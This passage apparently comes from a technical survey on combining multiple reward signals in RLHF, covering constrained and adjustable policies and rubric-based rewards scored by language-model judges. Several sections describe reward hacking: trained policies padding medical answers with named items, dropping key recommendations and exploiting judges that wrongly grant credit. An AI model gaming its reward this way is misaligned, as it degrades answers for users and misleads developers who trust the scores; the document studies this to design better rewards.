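For example, suppose one response has centred scores of 5 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, while another scores 1 on both. The ordinary sum favours the first by 3 to 2. The transformed scores total −2.13 for the first and −0.63 for the second, which correspond to probabilities of 12% and 53% of being good on both attributes. Raising the first response's helpfulness from 5 to 6 would add only 0.004 to its transformed total, whereas raising its harmlessness from −2 to −1 would add 0.81.

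Wang, Nagpal and colleagues report that their method of combining attribute scores substantially improves on adding them up when training models to be both helpful and harmless. The policy still receives one number per response, so the result is evidence for a better way of combining scores but not for giving each attribute a separate objective.

### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A developer may find it easier to say how much harm is acceptable than how much helpfulness is worth a unit of harm. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, called the cost. It maximises average helpfulness while keeping average cost below a limit d. Training maximises

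J_helpfulness − λ · (J_cost − d),

and adjusts λ as it goes. If the policy's cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls.

Suppose a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.05 for cost, a refusal scores 0.2 and 0, and the limit on average cost is 0.01. The best policy within that limit gives the full answer 20% of the time, for an average helpfulness of 0.36. At λ = 16, the two responses are equally good because the full answer's 0.8 points of extra helpfulness equal its cost penalty of 16 × 0.05. Without a KL penalty, a slightly lower fixed λ would make the policy always answer, and a slightly higher one would make it always refuse.

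Since the constrained optimum also maximises a weighted sum, the constraint doesn't make any new policies available. Constrained training finds the weight that meets the limit, which the developer would otherwise have to look for by trial and error. This form of limit applies to the average across responses, so it permits some quite harmful responses if enough others are harmless.

Constrained RLHF (Moskovitz et al., 2023) limits each reward model's score to counter reward hacking. Moskovitz and colleagues first look for the score at which each reward model stops being a useful guide to quality, then train the policy not to push the score past that point. Fixed weights would keep rewarding higher scores, but in constrained RLHF an attribute's effective weight falls as its score reaches the ceiling and can turn negative.

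### What a policy loses when its weights don't suit the user

*One Model for All* (2026) points out that ordinary RLHF commits the policy to a single average preference that the developer chose. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) analyses how much is lost when users' weights differ from those used in training. He compares a policy trained on one set of weights with an ideal system that learns the user's weights first and then picks the best response the starting model could give.

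Suppose response A scores 1 for correctness and 0 for brevity, and response B scores 0 for correctness and 1 for brevity. Half the users give correctness a weight of 0.7 and brevity 0.3, and the other half want the reverse. With a weak KL penalty, a policy trained for the first group almost always gives A, which is worth 0.7 to that group and 0.3 to the other. The ideal system gives each group its preferred response, worth 0.7 to everyone. The second group therefore loses 0.4, and the average loss across all users is 0.2.

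Gans proves that the fixed policy does strictly worse on average whenever the two sets of weights have different best responses and the KL penalty is weak enough. He calls the loss a capability tax, because training has made the model very unlikely to give responses that other users would have preferred. If the same response is best under both sets of weights, the loss disappears as the penalty weakens. Getting the weights wrong on near-duplicate attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2, should therefore cause little loss.

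He suggests a stronger KL penalty as a precaution, because the policy then keeps more of its original variety. In the example, though, the penalty only moves some of the loss from the second group to the first. With β at 1 and a starting model that gives both responses equally often, the second group's loss falls from 0.4 to 0.24, but the first group now loses 0.16, so the average loss is still 0.2. No choice of training weights would lower that average either, because A and B are each worth 0.5 on average across all users. Lowering it requires giving the two groups different responses.

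The comparison favors the ideal system because it finds the best response without sampling. A real system would have to sample responses from the starting model and select one. If the best response has a probability of one in a thousand, even 405 samples would include it only about a third of the time. Gans accepts that training the weights into the policy can be the better choice when sampling is slow or expensive. He also proves that, with a stable objective and an accurate reward, this training never makes the average result worse.

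### How to adjust a policy after training

The simplest way to cover many sets of weights is to train a separate policy for each, known as multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF). MODPO, an extension of direct preference optimisation, needs less compute for each run because it avoids reinforcement learning. It fits reward models for the other attributes and uses their scores to adjust how strongly the policy should favour the chosen response in each pair. If the chosen response is more helpful but less safe, for instance, the policy learns to favour it less. The same reward models work with any set of weights, but as Lee, Cho and Park (2026) point out in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, each set still needs its own policy. A MODPO policy therefore can't be adjusted to new weights after training.

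Rewarded Soups trains one policy per attribute from the same starting model and then averages their parameters:

θ(w) = Σₖ wₖ · θₖ.

For a user who weights helpfulness at 0.7 and harmlessness at 0.3, parameter averaging adds 70% of each parameter in the helpfulness policy to 30% of the same parameter in the harmlessness policy. This takes no further training. But averaging parameters isn't the same as averaging probabilities, so the convexity argument doesn't show that the result will be on the Pareto front. Multi-objective decoding instead combines the policies' predictions for each next word, which requires running every policy for every response.

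Other methods train one policy and put the user's preferences in the prompt. *MOSLIM* (Zhang, Jiang and Yang, 2025) adds tags that name one to three attributes and a level for each, such as helpfulness at level 5. A reward model with one classification head per attribute classifies the response without the tags in its input, and a formula turns the classifications into a single reward for matching the requested levels. Training on randomly chosen tags exposes the policy to many combinations before a user requests one. Requesting a level also suits attributes such as verbosity, for which more isn't always better.

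Lee and colleagues put weights in the prompt instead, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and train the policy with PPO on the matching weighted sum. Training mostly on balanced weights worked best of three fixed choices for one pair of attributes but worst for another. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore keeps shifting training towards the weights on which the policy currently performs worst.

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, put the weights into the network itself. Their method, LambdaMix, leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for each attribute:

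parameters = base + Σₖ wₖ · adapterₖ.

The formula resembles that of Rewarded Soups, but the adapters are trained together. During training, the same weights determine how the adapters are mixed to generate responses and how much each reward counts, so the method also trains the mixtures that users will request.

### How adjustable policies compare with fixed ones

Karouzos and Aletras compared LambdaMix with ten fixed-weight policies, five trained with GRPO and five with GDPO, on prompts that test helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B with equal weights. The range is the difference between a policy's highest and lowest average score as the weights change.

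| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Range in helpfulness | Range in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, GDPO | 5.040 | 7.747 | – | – |
| Weights in the prompt | 5.380 | 8.164 | 0.300 | 0.379 |
| LambdaMix | 5.586 | 8.487 | 1.931 | 1.982 |

LambdaMix took one training run, while each set of fixed policies took five. With equal weights, it beat all ten fixed policies on both scores. No policy can beat an optimal fixed policy on both attributes without a higher KL divergence, so either LambdaMix moved further from the base model or the fixed runs stopped well short of their best. The policy with weights in the prompt also beat the GDPO policy on both scores, although changing its weights had little effect, so being adjustable probably doesn't explain much of the lead. The comparison's set-up may explain more, since the paper compares the total training for LambdaMix with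 that for the whole set of fixed policies, and a single fixed policy may have trained on fewer responses than LambdaMix.

LambdaMix also covered a wider range of good trade-offs than the other adjustable methods on all three Qwen models, but on Olmo 3 7B, a method that chooses between separately trained adapters did better.

Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on a similar task and report that MAESTRO matches or beats separate policies trained for each set of weights. They show this comparison only in plots. Their tables, which average five runs, compare MAESTRO with the other adjustable methods. At the weights where each method did worst, MAESTRO had a weighted score of 0.760, compared with 0.407 for the next best method and 0.293 for Rewarded Soups. MAESTRO also kept its lead when reward models not used in training graded the same responses. Rewards-in-Context, a method that writes target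 scores into the prompt, did badly under these new graders, which suggests that it had overfit to the reward models used in training.

Lee and colleagues found little benefit from adjustable weights in summarisation. The scores for summary quality and faithfulness were nearly independent, so improving one rarely required lowering the other.

Both Lee and colleagues and Zhang, Jiang and Yang report training costs in GPU hours:

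| Method | Lee and colleagues, 2 attributes | Zhang, Jiang and Yang, 3 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed-weight policy | 9.3 | 196 |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.5 | 400 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 300 |
| The team's own adjustable policy | 8.95 | 164 |

The 9.3 hours is an average over eleven fixed-weight runs, for which Lee and colleagues list a total of 101.94 hours. In both studies, an adjustable policy took slightly less time to train than a single fixed policy. MOSLIM's shorter training time may come partly from using one reward model, while the fixed-weight method it was compared with used three. That difference is unrelated to adjustability.

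MOSLIM's lead over the fixed-weight policy looks too large. With the most detailed set of levels, MOSLIM scored 3.14 for helpfulness, 3.01 for honesty and 0.76 for harmlessness, against 2.00, 2.45 and 0.69 for the fixed-weight policy. Fixed-weight training came last on all three attributes, behind even Rewarded Soups, whereas Lee and colleagues treat it as the standard that adjustable methods should aim for. It is more likely that the fixed-weight policy was poorly trained than that fixed weights are a weak method. MOSLIM's control over the attributes was also uneven, since requesting higher levels raised helpfulness from 2.5 to 3.8 but harmlessness only from 0.72 to 0.77.

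Training may not always be necessary. *MATO* (2026) found that putting the weights in a model's prompt generally gave higher overall scores than MORLHF, Rewards-in-Context or multi-objective decoding, though the trained methods responded more smoothly to changes in the weights. But Lee and colleagues found that prompting alone barely changed their base model's responses. MAESTRO's responses varied four to five times as much, even on a pair of attributes it hadn't been trained on.

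## Is it better to score separate criteria or to ask a language-model judge for one verdict?

A reward model with attribute heads scores responses on the same few attributes for every prompt. Much recent training instead takes its reward from a language model that uses a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt. This judge can score each criterion separately, and the developer then adds up the results, or it can consider the whole list and return one score. Two studies compared these methods on the same criteria, and the single score did better overall in both. In the more detailed study, however, training with either method made medical answers less appropriate than before training.

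### One rubric, scored both ways

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, call the two forms explicit and implicit aggregation. The explicit form is a weighted sum:

reward = Σₖ wₖ · cₖ / Σₖ wₖ,

where cₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets criterion k, and 0 otherwise. The language model that writes the rubric labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and these labels carry weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. In the implicit form, the judge sees all the criteria with their labels and rates the response from 1 to 10.

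One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq because correcting the acidosis too quickly can cause complications. The table applies five of the rubric's seven criteria to two invented responses. Response A recommends the safe dose and explains why, without any calculation. Response B calculates the dose and recommends the full 780 mEq.

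| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Explains why the correction is only partial | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Reward (total divided by 3.7) | | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Summing the criterion scores ranks the response with the overdose higher, partly because the criteria overlap. A response that shows the steps also applies the formula, so one calculation earns 1.7 of the 3.7 points.

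A judge that gives one rating might give the dose the most weight and score A an 8 and B a 3. It might instead count the criteria met and rate B higher, and the rating alone wouldn't show how it was produced. With separate verdicts, the developer can see that B failed on the dose and can reverse the ranking by raising that criterion's weight above 1.3.

### The same criteria, added up or judged together

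Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 20,000 science questions. They report that the implicit form gave the best results overall. For the medical runs, they plot the overall score and five component scores on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, but they give no scores for the explicit form.

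This result calls for caution because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the finished policies. Pitfall criteria, which make up 13% of the medical criteria, may also have put the explicit form at a disadvantage. Gunjal and colleagues say that these describe good behaviour, such as avoiding misinformation, so meeting one earns points. But one pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric begins "Does not mention the risks", and with a positive weight it would reward a response for leaving out the warning. A judge that reads the whole rubric can infer the intention from the pitfall label.

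*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a better-controlled comparison. The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical prompts, three times for each reward, and graded the policies with a different judge from the one used in training. They report scores for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each specific prompt, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

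| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria scored separately and added | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria in blocks, each block all or nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the single score beat training on the sum on both measures, but it recovered only 38% of the appropriateness lost with the sum. Supervised training on ready-made responses did better than either, raising appropriateness to 66.3 and coverage to about 35, although accuracy on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, fell from 65.2 to 59.5.

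The effect of training on the sum depends on the subject. On a smaller set of prompts, it lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The single score also beat the sum in dialogue. In science, the single score recovered at most 3.2 points, perhaps because the science criteria require whole derivations, and a long list of such criteria is hard to judge at once.

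### Why the sum did so badly

The summed reward favoured easy criteria, as in the mathematics runs, where format and length were easier to learn than accuracy. A reminder to drink water could add as much to the reward as a correct decision about urgency. The team checked this before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy can therefore increase its reward by dropping the key recommendation and adding a medical term.

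The trained policy wrote about four times as much as the untrained one. When asked about a baby with a fever, it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. But length doesn't seem to be the main cause of the drop in appropriateness, since halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter and left appropriateness at 27.1. Changing the criteria's weights didn't help either (appropriateness was 25.3), and a KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning.

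Grouping criteria into all-or-nothing blocks changes how much reward the policy gains by meeting one more criterion. Suppose a block has three criteria with a weight of 1 each, and the policy meets each of the other two half the time, independently. Meeting the third then adds 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 points on average, compared with 1 point if the criteria were scored separately and summed. If the policy meets each of the other two 90% of the time, meeting the third adds 2.43 points. The reward therefore favours completing a block over meeting easy criteria in several blocks.

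The block scores are still added together, so it matters how the criteria are grouped. In the bicarbonate example, putting the two dose criteria in one block and the three calculation criteria in another would leave the rewards at 0.46 and 0.54. Putting all five in a single block would give both responses 0, and GRPO would have nothing to learn from. When the team put all the criteria in one block, all the responses to a prompt got the same reward about two thirds of the time.

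*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) examines conditional rewards for rubrics, in which a criterion earns credit only if the response meets its prerequisites. If credit for the calculation depended on a safe dose, Response B would earn nothing. But someone has to specify these dependencies for each rubric.

### How much comes from having a list at all

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated checklists of yes-or-no questions for 130,000 user instructions. A 72-billion-parameter judge scored each item from 0 to 100, and a small program checked items such as required keywords. The team took a weighted average of the item scores for each response and used the higher-scoring response in each pair as the chosen one for direct preference optimisation.

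They also trained a policy on overall scores that the same judge gave without a checklist. On InFoBench, which tests whether responses meet the requirements in an instruction, the untrained model scored 78.1, the checklist policy 84.1 and the policy trained on overall scores 76.1. This comparison changes two things at once, because without a checklist, the judge had no criteria to apply and gave only one score.

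Results from Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the criteria themselves account for much of the difference. Their judge gave a single rating whether or not it had a rubric. On a HealthBench subset, the trained policy scored 23.9% without a rubric and 32.0% with one, even though the model that wrote the rubric had no reference answer. When that model had a reference answer, the score rose to 35.9%.

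Viswanathan and colleagues also graded policies by type of constraint on another benchmark, FollowBench. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the response met every constraint:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Format | Style | Situation | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 60.0 |
| Overall reward from Skywork-Reward | 62.7 | 88.0 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Combined reward from ArmoRM | 62.0 | 89.3 | 71.8 | 58.4 |
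| Checklist reward | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 66.4 |

Each reward did best on the kind of test it most resembled. Both reward models improved format and style but made responses worse at respecting the situation and the requested content, while the checklist reward improved all four. On AlpacaEval, which measures overall preference, the Skywork-Reward policy won 44.8% of comparisons and the checklist policy won 36.2%.

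An earlier paper, *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024), used 12 broad principles, such as factuality and toxicity, instead of criteria for each prompt. It trained a preference model for each principle on GPT-3.5's comparisons and combined the models' scores as the reward for PPO. Crowdworkers strongly preferred a 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way to one trained with a single preference model. In GPT-4-Turbo's evaluations, the advantage shrank as models got larger.

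Williams tried seven ways of combining the scores, including a weighted sum, the minimum, the median and a form of product, and found no clear difference between them. The method mattered a great deal in the medical results, perhaps because those criteria were yes-or-no checks that a policy could often pass by adding a sentence, while Williams's preference models gave every response a continuous score for a broad principle. Williams also measured only overall preference, so a shift in the balance between principles could have gone unnoticed.

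### Which criteria policies neglect

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on summed rubric rewards from a fairly accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading language models then compared the trained model's medical answers with the original model's. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they were not.

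The judges also rated the answers on seven-point scales. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. So the claim that every attribute improves is false here, even though the rubric score went up.

To find out why, Mahmoud and colleagues classified nearly 13,000 criteria. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Another 8.6% went to criteria that require the judge to check whether a claim is true or whether the response avoids something. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the presence criteria to meeting 42.5%, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the other kind. It gained roughly 13 points of reward from the presence criteria and lost roughly 0.2 from the others, so training put little pressure on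 it to correct the decline.

They suspect that the rubrics lack enough penalties, because it is easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could go wrong. This fits the medical comparison above, in which judging the whole list at once still left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model. If no criterion mentions padding, a judge that follows the list is unlikely to mark a response down for it.

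Useful penalties are hard to write. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the penalties (“pitfall” criteria) from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They think a language model may not anticipate a policy's likely mistakes well enough to write useful pitfalls. Viswanathan and colleagues instead added one general requirement to every checklist, that the response answer the request without off-topic material, after early policies learned to write an overview of a response rather than the response itself.

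### When the judge gives credit wrongly

Even a complete rubric fails if the judge credits criteria that a response doesn't meet. Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-120B with GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper judge that Gunjal and colleagues used. They measured both against the majority verdict of the three reference judges. On medical answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its verdicts, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in 4.8%.

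The weaker judge's errors became more common during training. Every 25 steps, the team examined the criteria that the training judge had newly credited the policy with meeting. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, all three reference judges rejected 39% of these new credits at the start of medical training and 65% later on. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor predictor of how often the policy will later earn reward by mistake.

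*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the bias. Viswanathan and colleagues averaged 25 scores for each checklist item, which would cut independent noise to a fifth but leave any bias unchanged.

The wrong credits fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the judge credited something the response had only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a match on the general topic. The first group is a problem for all-or-nothing blocks, because combining criteria creates the kind of compound requirement that judges tend to misread. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the judge gave one verdict per block. A developer could avoid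 this problem by asking for a verdict on each criterion and having a program check whether all of them are positive.

Two tests of a language-model judge require a separate verdict on each criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests directly for false credit by deleting the required evidence from a response and checking whether the judge still accepts the criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects.

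### What a single verdict hides

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a response that has the right final answer but lacks the reasoning the rubric requires. This failure is visible in separate verdicts on each criterion but hidden in a preference between two responses.

A single verdict also gives each criterion less influence. With ten equally weighted criteria, a one-point difference on one criterion changes the overall score by a tenth of a point, and differences on the other nine can easily hide it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) estimates in an informal analysis that, with K equally weighted criteria, the signal about each one falls to roughly 1/K² of its full strength, or a hundredth when K is ten. Adding up separate verdicts brings back part of this problem, but normalising each reward first can reduce it.

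Overall verdicts can also depend heavily on the judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges, given no rubric, compared science answers from the untrained model with those from the policy trained on the sum. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. Separate verdicts on each quality would at least have shown which qualities the judges disagreed about.

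But separate verdicts aren't necessarily independent. The judges that Mahmoud and colleagues used gave all their verdicts on a response in one call, which could allow a halo effect. Making a separate call for each criterion takes more compute, and grading can already take a lot. Viswanathan and colleagues needed about four days on eight GPUs to score their checklists.

### Giving less weight to unreliable criteria

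A developer who scores criteria separately can reduce the influence of those that the judge scores badly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, propose a way to do this without further training. They had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules, and computed the entropy of each rule's ratings, H = −Σ p · ln p, where p is the share of responses with a given rating. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the response that people preferred, with a correlation of −0.93 across the ten rules. The weights are therefore

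wₖ = e^(−Hₖ/2) / Σⱼ e^(−Hⱼ/2).

If one rule had an entropy of 0.5 and another had 1.5, their weights would be 0.62 and 0.38, respectively. Li and colleagues report that this weighting beats equal weights and an ordinary overall head on RewardBench's safety pairs. The result doesn't show how well a policy trained on the weighted sum would follow each safety rule.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee that a rule is useful. A rule that gives every response full marks has an entropy of 0, while one that gives every preferred response 1 and every rejected response 0 has an entropy of 0.69. The formula would give the useless rule 59% of the weight and the perfect one 41%. Li and colleagues also prove that preference training gives almost no weight to a rule that fails to rate preferred responses higher, but a rule can have widely spread ratings without failing in this way. Entropy may work for safety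 because most responses obey most rules, so scattered ratings are a sign of a vague rule. For an attribute on which responses differ, such as helpfulness, the method could penalise informative ratings.

Another option is to replace each yes-or-no verdict with the judge's probability of "yes", so that uncertain verdicts count for less. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that confident judges give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the result is nearly the same as adding up yes-or-no verdicts.

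*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a model from exam design, predicting how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. In the model's standard version, a response of quality q meets a criterion with probability σ(a(q − b)), where b is the difficulty and a the sharpness. A verdict on a criterion with a sharpness of 2 then counts four times as much as one with a sharpness of 0.5. Training Qwen3.5-4B on this reward raised the average criterion score across four datasets by 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO. When the judge scored only half of the criteria, chosen for how informative they were, the result was within 0.1 points of GRPO with all of them.

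This method assumes that every criterion in a rubric becomes more likely to be met as one underlying quality improves. If criteria conflict, as coverage and appropriateness did in the medical runs, no single measure of quality can represent them all. A higher average score could then hide a decline on some criteria.
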